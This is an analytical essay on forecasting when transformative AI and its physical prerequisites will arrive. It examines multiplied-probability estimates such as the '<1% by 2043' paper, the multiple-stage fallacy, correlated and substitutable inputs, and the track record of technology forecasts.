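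The tables also leave out knowledge. Lee thinks it could take decades to restart the world's chip factories if everyone who works in them vanished and only the machines and textbooks remained, because thousands of people know the right settings for particular machines. Cotra expects companies to train AI on such work because it would be profitable, and AI to get better at learning by trial and error. Her point about profit is convincing for chip factories, where there is a lot of money to be made, but less so for their many obscure suppliers.

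People might also have to keep doing a few tasks. If one task in 20 still needed them, Binder thinks production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from other jobs could move to that task. The weak-link formula gave a much smaller gain for automating 95% of the economy, largely because it didn't allow for this movement. Workers could easily switch to loading boxes, but switching to repairing lithography machines would be slow. Lee adds that the remaining tasks are scattered, so workers also have to be in the right place, such as a mine in Chile where a machine has stopped.

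### Estimating one technology at a time

Forecasters can't tell from a growth rate for the whole economy when a particular technology will arrive. In July 2026, Epoch AI proposed estimating each technology's arrival separately. A researcher would define the technology precisely, state what AI can do and how much of it there is, and work out how long that AI would need to develop the technology. The only public example Epoch AI could think of was Binder's work on energy.

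The proposal builds on exploratory engineering, in which people work out whether physics allows a machine long before anyone can build it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuel rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI chose these cases because they succeeded and admits that a full list would look worse. Both men showed what was possible but could not say when it would happen, and predicting the timing is the harder part of the proposal.

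To address the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligent system would do, Epoch AI suggests starting with a billion AI systems that only match the best human experts. If those systems could develop a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. This argument can't rule a technology out, because smarter systems might develop what expert-level ones could not.

For many technologies, the estimate will depend on how much of the work is waiting. Suppose a technology needs ten years of thinking and three years of tests that nobody can shorten. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, development takes 4 years instead of 13. If AI does it a hundred times faster, development takes 3.1 years, so the extra speed saves less than a year. Running more tests at the same time helps only if they don't depend on each other's results.

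Binder's solar system would face such a wait. Its batteries have to last a year, and the simplest way to test this is to run some for a year. In that time, a system that doubled every 16 days would double almost 23 times. AI might predict the result from shorter tests at high temperatures, or the builders might accept the risk and replace any batteries that failed. Forecasters estimating development time would have to state which approach they assume, because a year-long test could take longer than building the first power stations.

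## Is it sound to multiply the odds of every necessary condition?

If a milestone needs several complementary technologies, the obvious way to estimate its odds by a given year is to multiply the probabilities that each technology will be ready by then. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) does this with ten conditions and gets 0.4%. The paper, an entry in a contest on the future of AI held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is probably the most explicit forecast of this kind.

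### The ten conditions

The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable work at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and set the price at $25 for the equivalent of an hour's human work. The definition includes manual work, so automating only cognitive work would not satisfy it. A superhuman AI that cost too much for most jobs would not satisfy it either. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AGI in a looser sense was far more likely by 2043.

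*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, their Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, gives the probabilities below. Each assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
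| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

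The calculation uses the product rule, which for three conditions is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The rule holds whether or not the conditions influence one another, so a critic has to show that some of the probabilities are wrong or that the milestone could happen without one of the conditions.

The result is low largely because the deadline is early. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability at 41% by 2100, and Sanders guessed, "without much thought", that it might be 3% by 2053. The extra decade would give people more time to build chip factories, collect training data and recover from setbacks.

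### Where the cost and chip figures come from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ computer operations a second. They think early AGI might need from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵, because the first versions would be inefficient.

An H100 chip does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the data-centre costs used earlier for electricity supply, it costs about $1.40 an hour, including its share of the building and the power. Matching even the lower brain estimate would take 100,000 of them, at $140,000 an hour. With the future chips Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had in mind, which would be a hundred times as cost-effective, it would still cost $1,400 an hour. To get below $25 an hour, AGI would have to need less than about a fiftieth of the computing power in that estimate. The 16% is therefore mainly a judgement about how far below the brain estimate AGI's needs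 could fall. One forum commenter who tried the online version of the calculation found that the result depended heavily on the chance that AGI needs less than a thousandth of that computing power.

The 46% for chips and power is an average over the same uncertainty. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered a wide range of computing needs, judged how likely manufacturers were to meet each in time, and weighted those chances by how likely each need was. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI needs little computing power, a 30% chance that it needs a moderate amount and a 20% chance that it needs a great deal. If the chances of building enough are 75%, 25% and 5%, the weighted average is 0.375 + 0.075 + 0.01, or 46%.

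For this figure, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also assume that the cost condition holds, which rules out most cases where AGI needs enormous numbers of chips. They assume a world on course for AGI, where people build chip factories and power plants far faster than in 2023. Without these assumptions, they would have given a much lower figure.

### How the 2023 premises look in 2026

The brain estimate of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second now looks far too high for office work. AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, enough for some 20 million H100s. If each AI worker needed that much computing power, all those chips together could run only 20 to 200 workers. Yet by August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation alone was using three workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of its staff. Those agents still needed a lot of human help, so their use doesn't show what a complete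 replacement would cost. But if a drop-in remote worker ran on one H100, as Epoch AI assumes for modelling, it would cost about an eighteenth of the $25 limit.

In 2023, a commenter had already tested the brain estimate against self-driving cars. If driving takes 1% of a brain, the estimate implies at least 10¹⁸ operations a second, but the cars' computers perform about 10¹⁴. Sanders called this an excellent argument but replied that the cars were still worse than people at handling unfamiliar roads and rare events, which might require far more computing power. He also said that lowering the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10–20 percentage points to the cost figure. The final result would then be 0.6–0.9%, still below 1%.

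The learning condition rests on a distinction between tasks that computers can simulate well and tasks they can't, and this distinction has held up better. A computer can simulate Go perfectly and score each game immediately, so an AI system can practise millions of games in a few days. Driving simulators are imperfect and real crashes are expensive, so companies have to send out cars, study the results and send them out again. Sanders had trouble imagining how AI could become the world's best swimming instructor by practising on thousands of children at once.

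Since then, AI has improved very quickly at software, where a computer can check much of the work, and more slowly at physical tasks. The 40% therefore seems too low for office work and easier to defend for manual work. But AI may not need to learn faster than people. A doctor spends years in medical school and cannot copy that training into a colleague, whereas a company has to train an AI doctor only once. Slow learning then matters mainly if AGI arrives late. Sanders noted that if it came in 2038, little time would be left to train it for every job before the deadline.

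For chips and power, the answer depends on how much computation training will need. Sanders mentioned a range of 3 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10³⁵ operations for an early AGI. Epoch AI expected training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ to be possible by 2030. If they then grew 2.5-fold a year, they would reach the bottom of Sanders's range in about 2033 and the top in about 2045, two years after the 2043 deadline. Once the system was trained, running a billion AI workers on one H100 each would take about fifty times the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the world would reach that capacity in a little over four years, and it would require roughly 360 GW even if chips became 40% more efficient each year. Shortages of memory and lithography machines make such growth doubtful in the next few years, but much less doubtful over the whole period to 2043.

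### How much do the early conditions matter?

Suppose this evidence leads a forecaster to raise the probability for algorithms to 95% and those for learning and cost to 90% each. The table shows how these and some other changes affect the result.

| Change to the 2023 figures | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Nothing can derail AGI, other figures unchanged | 1.1% |
| Algorithms 95%, learning 90%, cost 90% | 8% |
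| Algorithms, learning and cost all certain | 10% |
| Algorithms 95%, and learning, cost, robots, and chips and power all 90% | 24% |

The more optimistic view of software and cost raises the result twentyfold, but only to 8%. The two conditions on hardware, one for robots and one for chips and power, have a 28% chance of both being met, and the chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment is 38%, so these seven conditions alone limit the result to about 10%. An optimist about AI who accepts the rest of the list should therefore spend more time studying factories and the risk of war than the next AI model.

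The 8% is probably too low even on those assumptions, because it leaves the later probabilities unchanged. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if AGI came by 2043, it would come near the end of the period, so a three-year delay caused by a war could easily push it past 2043. Sanders agreed that such events would be much less likely to matter if AGI were easier to build and so could come earlier.

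The result also depends on how the milestone is defined. One commenter thought the contest was really about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, which an expensive superhuman system without robots might do. Leaving out the conditions for cost and robots raises the 2023 result from 0.4% to about 4%, and leaving out chips and power as well raises it to 9%. Research automation doesn't need a robot workforce either, so a forecaster can't use the 0.4% to forecast it.

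### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several commenters accused Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy: listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them into a tiny number. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* cites the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 described six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign might fail and gave him a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump won. An average of 52% per stage is enough to produce the 2% figure.

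In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the most important mistake is to estimate a later stage without assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. In Yudkowsky's view, Silver probably pictured the Trump of 2015 reaching the later primaries, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already won many primaries. Learning that Trump could win early contests should have raised Silver's estimate for the later ones.

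People also avoid probabilities that sound overconfident. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that in late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implied about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Many people would have called such numbers reckless without a market price to support them.

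Reluctance to assign high probabilities matters a great deal when there are ten conditions. Ten probabilities of 60% multiply to 0.6%, ten of 80% to 11%, and ten of 90% to 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that getting above 10% would take probabilities that "feel unreasonably high", but an average of just under 80% is enough. Whether 80% is unreasonable depends on the condition, and the feeling that it is too high is a poor guide when forecasters apply it to all ten.

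They knew of the fallacy and had checked their own work for it. Sanders replied that they had used conditional probabilities throughout and invited critics to supply their own. The challenge is fair, since naming the fallacy does not identify a wrong number. Some commenters did identify one. If chip production had expanded massively, for example, much less of it would probably be in Taiwan, so a Chinese invasion would do less damage. Sanders conceded that their estimate for war might rely too much on where factories were in 2023.

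### Inputs that can make up for one another

Even correct conditional probabilities give the wrong answer if the conditions are not all necessary. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that AGI needs, and plentiful chips can make up for poor algorithms.

Suppose a milestone needs a thousandfold gain in effective compute. Over the forecast period, chips and algorithms will each improve either 10-fold or 100-fold, independently and with equal probability. A forecaster who divides the work equally requires about a 32-fold gain from each. Each has a 50% chance of achieving that, so multiplying the odds gives 25%. But a 100-fold gain in one and a 10-fold gain in the other would also be enough. The milestone is missed only if both improve 10-fold, so its true probability is 75%.

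A commenter made the same point with five uncertain quantities. The chance that all five exceed their averages may be only 3%, but their sum exceeds its average about half the time. Sanders answered that the paper's probabilities were conditional, which does not address this objection. He had a better answer for chips and power. The paper averages over different computing needs there, so it does account for the possibility that good algorithms reduce the number of factories required. The robot condition might need similar treatment. The commenter thought very capable AI could work through existing robots, and human-level AI might manage with humanoid robots costing millions of dollars each.

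The ten conditions also include five kinds of bad luck and no good luck. Another commenter suggested adding three events that might bring AGI back within reach: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. At 5% each, there is a 14% chance that at least one of them happens. With the 2023 figures, the calculation becomes

(99% × 14%) + (1% × 38%) = about 14%.

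The 99% is the chance that AGI is not on course for 2043, leaving derailments aside, and the 38% is the chance of avoiding every derailment if AGI is on course. Sanders called the change "very reasonable".

The 5% figures are guesses, and probably high. As the commenter admitted, one lucky event may not be enough if AGI would otherwise miss the deadline by decades. But even at 1% each, the result is about 3%, eight times the published 0.4%. That forecast can be right only if the routes the forecaster left out have a combined probability close to zero.

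The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite danger to adding conditions until a likely event looks nearly impossible. Listing more routes can make an unlikely event look almost certain. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, but a forecaster who overestimates each at 20% gets 89%.

### Conditions that share causes

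If three conditions each have a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 12.5% if they are independent and 50% if they always occur together.

AI conditions probably fall between these extremes. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each of three conditions has an 80% chance if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow, so each has a 50% chance overall. The chance of all three is then the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, or 26%. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the same answer. Once the first condition holds, fast progress is more likely, so the second has a 68% chance. Once both hold, the third has a 76% chance. A forecaster who used 50% each time would get 12.5%, less than half the correct figure.

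Cost, learning, algorithms and chip production seem to share causes in this way. Investment pays for all of them, and success in one attracts money for the others. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that the conditions are strongly related, so their estimate for chips and power was much higher than it would have been if they had considered that condition alone.

But shared causes can also lower the result. They expected a world close to AGI to face more risk from war, regulation and engineered pandemics than other worlds, but less from natural pandemics. One commenter disagreed about regulation, arguing that strict rules would also slow algorithms and chips, so strict regulation is less likely to exist if both have advanced quickly.

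Disasters may also be correlated. A commenter argued that the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War were linked, so the forecast should treat delays as a group. If the five kinds of derailment overlapped completely, the chance of avoiding them all would rise from 38% to 70%, the same as for war alone or regulation alone. Sanders replied that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century seemed fairly independent, and that each estimate already assumed the other disasters had not happened.

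The same evidence can also be counted against more than one condition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the slow progress of self-driving cars to argue that the algorithms were missing and that learning from the real world is slow. Their cost estimate also implied that the cars had far too little computing power. The commenter who raised this pointed out that any one of these problems could explain the delay. If missing algorithms were the whole explanation, the delay would be weak evidence about learning speed once the algorithms existed, and counting it against both conditions would make the result too low.

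### Early AI and the later conditions

The largest disagreement was about how much AI would help to build the technologies it still depended on. In the earlier example with robots, AI did the remaining work 2.5 times faster than people. With a similar speedup here, software that met the early conditions by 2035 would greatly improve the odds of having the robots and factories by 2043. One critic thought automated research would change the timeline so much that it should be central to any forecast.

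Sanders said their figures included some acceleration, but he argued that it was limited. If an AGI can't exist until people have built a vast number of chips, it can't help build them. Only less capable or more expensive systems could. This reasoning is correct, but it still allows for a lot of help, because such systems might already do most chip design and software research.

Even so, he doubted that they would change much. Companies choose not to hire millions of clever people who could work on AI, so he thought the limit was willingness to spend. He also assumed that AI research is half labour and half capital. In the standard model with σ = 1, making labour four times as productive would only double research output, and good ideas would become harder to find. Another commenter replied that an AI worker that cost as much as a human would still be a great bargain, since it could work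 around the clock and companies could copy it at will.

The evidence since 2023 suggests more acceleration than Sanders expected, but it does not settle how far that acceleration will go. METR's guess that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is about research. Nobody has yet observed AI making the construction of chip factories or power stations several times faster, which is what the later conditions require.

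### When multiplication works

Online shops routinely multiply conditional probabilities. If 40% of visitors open a product page, 20% of those put something in the basket and half of those pay, then 4% of visitors buy. The method works well here because every buyer has to pass through each stage and the shop measures each rate among the people who completed the previous stage.

Forecasters of AGI have no such measurements, so for each condition they have to imagine a world where the earlier ones have been met. To estimate the odds of a massive expansion of chip production, for example, they might picture how investors, governments and engineers would act once AI can do most office work for a few dollars an hour. Several commenters suspected that people can't do this reliably and instead picture a world too much like the present, which would make every later probability too low in a forecast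 like this one.

Forecasters can check the multiplication by estimating the chance that two related conditions both hold and comparing it with the product of their separate probabilities. If a forecaster gives the cost and chip conditions 50% each but thinks there is a 40% chance of both, the probability of the chip condition, given that the cost condition is met, should be 80%. Using fewer, broader conditions also leaves less room for small errors to accumulate, though Sanders warned that a broad category such as "delays" still needs separate evidence about wars and pandemics.

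Finally, every condition needs the same deadline and a definite meaning. One commenter complained that "algorithms for AGI" means little without stating how much computing power they may use, because an algorithm that fails on today's chips might work with a million times as many. If robots became cheap in 2044, the yes-or-no forecast for 2043 would count that as a complete failure, even though they were only a year late. A forecaster needs a range of dates for each condition to distinguish a short delay from a long one.

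## How should a forecaster weigh each dependency?

A forecaster who gives every input a range of dates, instead of a yes or no for one deadline, can work out how many years each input adds to the forecast. One workable procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the milestone. Physical transformation needs a robot workforce, for example, and research automation does not.
2. Test whether each input is necessary by asking whether the milestone could happen without it.
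3. List the substitutes for each necessary input, such as gas turbines for a late grid connection.
4. Estimate a range of dates for each input and each substitute.
5. Decide which dates share causes, such as investment or permits, and so tend to slip together.
6. Let AI shorten the work that remains once it arrives.
7. Delay each input by a year in the calculation and see how far the milestone moves.

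A milestone comes when its last necessary input is ready, and if several alternatives could meet a need, it is met when the first is ready. This holds whether the dates are fixed or uncertain, but when they are uncertain, the milestone's average date can be years away from the average date of any input.

### Combining uncertain dates

Suppose a milestone needs three inputs, and the forecaster expects each in 2035 with a standard deviation of five years. If the dates are normally distributed, each input has about a two-thirds chance of arriving between 2030 and 2040. If the dates are also independent, the last input arrives in 2039.2 on average. This is later than 2035 because the milestone needs all three inputs, and at least one of them is usually late.

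Shared causes shorten this wait. Let r be the correlation between the dates, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always move together. Then

average date = 2035 + 0.846 × 5 × √(1 − r),

where 0.846 is the average of the highest of three random draws from a standard bell curve. The table gives the results for several arrangements of inputs with the same range of dates.

| What the milestone needs | Average date | Chance by 2030 |
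|---|---|---|
| Three inputs, independent | 2039.2 | 0.4% |
| Three inputs, correlation 0.5 | 2038.0 | 3% |
| Three inputs, perfectly correlated | 2035.0 | 16% |
| Four inputs, independent | 2040.1 | 0.1% |
| Three inputs, each with one independent backup | 2035.6 | 2.5% |
| Any one of three independent alternatives | 2030.8 | 40% |

Ignoring a correlation of 0.5 makes the average date only 1.2 years too late, but it cuts the estimated chance of an early milestone to about an eighth of its correct value. Someone preparing for early AI should therefore care more about correlation than someone who only wants a central date.

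Substitutes matter even more. Giving each input one independent backup brings the average date forward by 3.6 years, while adding a fourth necessary input pushes it back by only 0.9 years. A forecaster who has listed the main inputs will probably learn more by looking for substitutes than by adding to the list. But real backups are rarely independent (gas turbines and nuclear reactors both need permits, for example), and a backup that is always late when the original is late saves no time.

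### Which input moves the answer most?

Suppose cognitive automation needs both AI software, expected in 2035 with a standard deviation of five years, and enough electricity, expected in 2030 with a standard deviation of three. If the dates are independent, the average date for having both is 2035.6. The electricity requirement adds only about 0.6 years because the electricity has only a one-in-five chance of arriving later than the software.

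The chance that an input comes last also measures its weight. If all the possible dates for an input become slightly later, the average date of the milestone becomes later by the same amount times that chance. A one-year delay in electricity therefore delays the milestone by about 0.2 years on average, and a one-year delay in software delays it by about 0.8. These weights change with the dates. If electricity slipped until its average date was also 2035, it would add 2.3 years to the milestone's average date instead of 0.6, and a further one-year delay would add another half a year.

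The calculation changes again if AI speeds up the remaining work on robots. Suppose that capable robots would be ready in 2040 without AI's help, that cognitive automation arrives in 2035, and that both dates have a standard deviation of five years. Once cognitive automation arrives, any remaining work on robots goes 2.5 times faster, as in the earlier example with fixed dates.

| | Without AI's help | With AI's help |
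|---|---|---|
| Average date of physical transformation | 2041.0 | 2037.4 |
| Cost of a one-year delay in cognitive automation | 0.24 years | 0.70 years |
| Cost of a one-year delay in robots | 0.76 years | 0.30 years |

With AI's help, cognitive automation replaces robots as the input that matters most, although neither of the original dates has changed.

### How wrong are technology forecasts?

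The standard deviation of five years is invented, but past forecasts give some idea of a realistic figure. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well simple trends would have predicted the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. They picked a date in the past, extended the trend of the previous few years and compared the result with what happened. Repeating this for every possible starting date gave more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

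In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. Shocks don't cancel out, so a cost that falls unusually far one year starts the next year from the lower level. In the simplest version, the average squared error of a forecast grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m,

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate, and the second from a mistaken estimate of the trend. For a ten-year forecast, the expression is 30 with five years of data and about 13 with 33 years, so the longer record reduces the typical error by about a third. Humanoid robots have only been on sale in large numbers for a few years, so any trend in their price deserves a wide range.

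Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this version predicts. Farmer and Lafond matched the errors well by allowing good and bad years to come in runs.

With that correction, a forecaster can convert their figures into dates. The price of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, and a ten-year forecast has a standard deviation of roughly a factor of two, which equals about seven years of average progress. Transistor prices fell by about 40% a year, and the standard deviation is a factor of three, which equals only 2.3 years at that rate. A forecaster can therefore be less certain about the price of transistors than of solar panels, yet more certain about when transistors will be cheap enough. A standard deviation of five years is a reasonable middle value, but it is probably too narrow for slowly improving energy technologies.

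These error estimates may be too small for some of the inputs AI needs. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose cost in the United States had risen. Fusion power and self-maintaining robots have no price history, so forecasters have to rely on expert opinion, and experts underestimated US nuclear costs by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Trend forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though there was much less data.

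Agreement between two trend forecasts is weak confirmation. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on experience, which assume that costs fall as a product's cumulative output grows. In the vast majority of cases, both methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. A forecaster who gets 2035 from both methods should not treat the two results as independent estimates.

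### Why closely linked parts improve slowly

The number of connections between a technology's parts may help explain why some technologies improve faster than others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a technology as a set of components, each of which affects some of the others. An engineer picks a component at random and tries a new version, which also changes the cost of every component it affects. The engineer keeps the new version only if the total cost of all these components falls.

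If each component affects d components, counting itself, cost in the long run falls in proportion to

(number of attempts)^(−1/(γd)),

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. Halving the cost therefore takes 2^(γd) times as many attempts. With γ = 1, that means twice as many attempts if the components are independent, eight times as many if each affects three and 32 times as many if each affects five. Connections slow progress because an improvement to one part often makes another part worse.

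In manufacturing, cost commonly falls by about 20% each time cumulative production doubles, which corresponds to γd = 3. This fits the model but is only weak evidence for it, since many combinations of γ and d give the same result. The match also assumes that the number of attempts grows with production.

When some components have more connections than others, the one that improves most slowly eventually makes up most of the cost and determines how fast the whole technology improves. In simulations with a single component of this kind, the cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. A smooth trend may therefore be a poor guide to a technology with one part that is hard to improve, such as a robot that works well but keeps breaking down. A forecaster might do better to give two date ranges for such a technology, one if engineers solve the problem soon and one if they do not.

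AI could make many more attempts than people, but if each attempt requires building a new machine, the number it can make also depends on factories and test sites.

### Which questions are worth answering?

A forecaster can rarely study every input in depth. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute report, describes a way to choose which questions to study. A conditional tree starts from the final question and adds earlier events that would change its probability. For each event, the forecaster estimates how likely it is and how likely the final outcome would be if it happened.

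A question's value is how far its answer would move the forecast on average. Suppose a forecaster gives cognitive automation a 40% chance by 2035 and sees an even chance that AI computing power will at least double in each of the next three years. The forecaster would raise the 40% to 50% if it did and lower it to 30% if it didn't, so the answer would move the forecast by 10 percentage points either way.

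By comparison, the forecaster thinks a war that stops chip exports from Taiwan has a 5% chance of happening by 2030. War would cut the forecast to 10%, and no war would raise it slightly, to 41.6%, so the average movement is 3 points. War would do far more damage than slow growth in computing power, but asking about it is less informative because the answer will probably be no. A government trying to prevent the damage would have good reason to rank war higher.

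McCaslin and colleagues tried the method on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records, and turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their minds. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

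The best question in the comparison was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and governments would respond ineffectually. Answering it would remove about 6% of the uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.14% for a popular question about when machines will match human intelligence. The ranking can't be used for timelines, where a question about matching human intelligence would matter a great deal. The sample was also very small, and the forecasters spent at most a minute on each question. Nobody will know whether the forecasters change their minds as much as they predicted until the questions are settled.

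The method is still useful for weighing dependencies. McCaslin and colleagues adjusted their questions' thresholds so that the answers were not nearly certain in advance. Similarly, asking whether AI data centres will use more electricity next year is almost worthless, but asking whether their capacity will double could be informative. An event can be informative without causing the milestone. A question about revenue from deep learning ranked third in the comparison, and a forecaster might use revenue as a sign of future investment in chips, power and research.

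### How published forecasts treat dependencies

Few published forecasts go through every step. Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model deals well with shared causes and with AI's contribution to its own development. AI that can do part of the work speeds up research on chips and software and adds to the economy, which pays for more chips. But the model has no separate conditions for war, regulation or an agreed pause. In 2023, with inputs chosen to give early dates, it produced an even chance of full automation by about 2034. Anyone who expects political delays would need to add them to that date.

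Epoch AI's GATE model has a similar loop for the whole economy. Investment in chips and software lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. The model also assumes that faster expansion costs more, which limits how quickly chip factories and data centres can be built, even when they would be profitable.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids most physical dependencies by forecasting a coding milestone. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. Robots and mines hardly affect the date, but chips and electricity do because they limit computing power.

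Some forecasts assume no political delays. Sentinel, a team that monitors global risks, asked its forecasters when AI would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task if there were no catastrophe and neither governments nor companies slowed its development. The combined estimate ran from 2028 to 2050, with a middle value of 2039. Readers who think a slowdown is likely should expect a later date.

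The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey whose forecasts include such delays. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050.

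That 2050 date applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI comes before 2100, so an expert with these views gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050. The median expert also expects three quarters of those cases to have happened by 2065. If the chance is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The date also depends on when a majority of the panel agrees, which could be years after the first such system exists.

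Experts answering the survey take into account chips, regulation and everything else they think relevant, but a single date doesn't show how much weight they gave each factor. The panel's estimates are at least more considered than the one-minute judgements about extinction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

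### Why do dates differ by twenty years?

Forecasts near 2030 and near 2050 are often about different milestones, so the gap between them need not reflect disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, but doesn't expect AGI until 2050. The median superforecaster's dates are 2028 and 2047.

Definitions don't explain everything. Sentinel's milestone is more demanding than the survey's AGI, yet its middle date is 11 years earlier. Ruling out slowdowns and catastrophes probably explains part of the gap, and the survey's requirement that a majority agree may explain a little more. The rest presumably reflects different views of AI progress. Such views also produce a wide range within Sentinel's estimate, since its forecasters all assumed that nobody would slow AI down.

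Views of AI progress can change quickly. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared forecasters' dates for roughly the same milestone, when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The company notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both work on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in early 2026, after rapid progress at Anthropic.

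There is some evidence that the surveyed experts underestimate AI progress. They predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% reliability would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching eight hours would take less than one and a half more doublings, or about ten months if the horizon doubles every seven months. The experts' date of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon therefore looks several years too late. Their date for AGI might also be too late, but it is unclear by how much, because AGI covers every office occupation and AI has improved fastest at software.

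Physical dependencies probably explain only a few years of the gap for cognitive automation, because none of these definitions requires robots. In the earlier forecast based on OpenAI's spending, slower growth in computing power causes a delay of four to seven years. For physical transformation and economic growth, dependencies could explain the whole gap. In the two simulations by Jones and Tonetti, for example, growth reaches 10% a year at dates decades apart.

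Two forecasters can estimate the split themselves. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests taking another person's breakdown of a question and filling in one's own probabilities. Forecasters can do the same with dates. Suppose Ana expects cognitive automation in 2030 and Ben expects physical transformation in 2050. Ana asks Ben when he expects cognitive automation, and he says 2041, so nine of the 20 years between their forecasts come from using different milestones. If Ben then accepts Ana's dates for chips and power and his answer moves to 2038, three more years come from their views of those dependencies. The remaining eight come from their views of AI progress. The split can change if they compare their assumptions in a different order, because chips matter more to someone who expects the software early.

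### Disagreement about the history of technology

Some differences may remain after this exercise. Fisher and Severini argue that forecasts of transformative AI rest largely on beliefs about how technology develops over long periods. Among other questions, they ask whether obstacles multiply faster than people find ways around them. If they do, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth is steady, and if innovations come faster, growth could accelerate towards a singularity.

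Some evidence supports the pessimistic answer. Fisher and Severini cite a finding that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, and other work suggesting that slow innovation in a few sectors holds back the sectors that depend on them. But pessimists have also made extrapolations that failed. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet in the early 2000s and expected use to level off at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising.

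Two people who agree on every listed date can still reach different forecasts because of these beliefs. In the three-input example, someone who expects more obstacles to appear might add a fourth input that nobody has thought of yet and get 2040.1. Someone who expects late inputs to be replaced might give each input a backup and get 2035.6.

Fisher and Severini doubt that evidence can resolve such disputes. Their doubt seems too pessimistic for technologies with a long price record, since Farmer and Lafond could test forecasts up to 20 years ahead. It is more convincing for self-maintaining robots or an economy that runs without human workers, which have no such record. For these, a forecaster can calculate the date with and without the unlisted obstacle and publish both dates.
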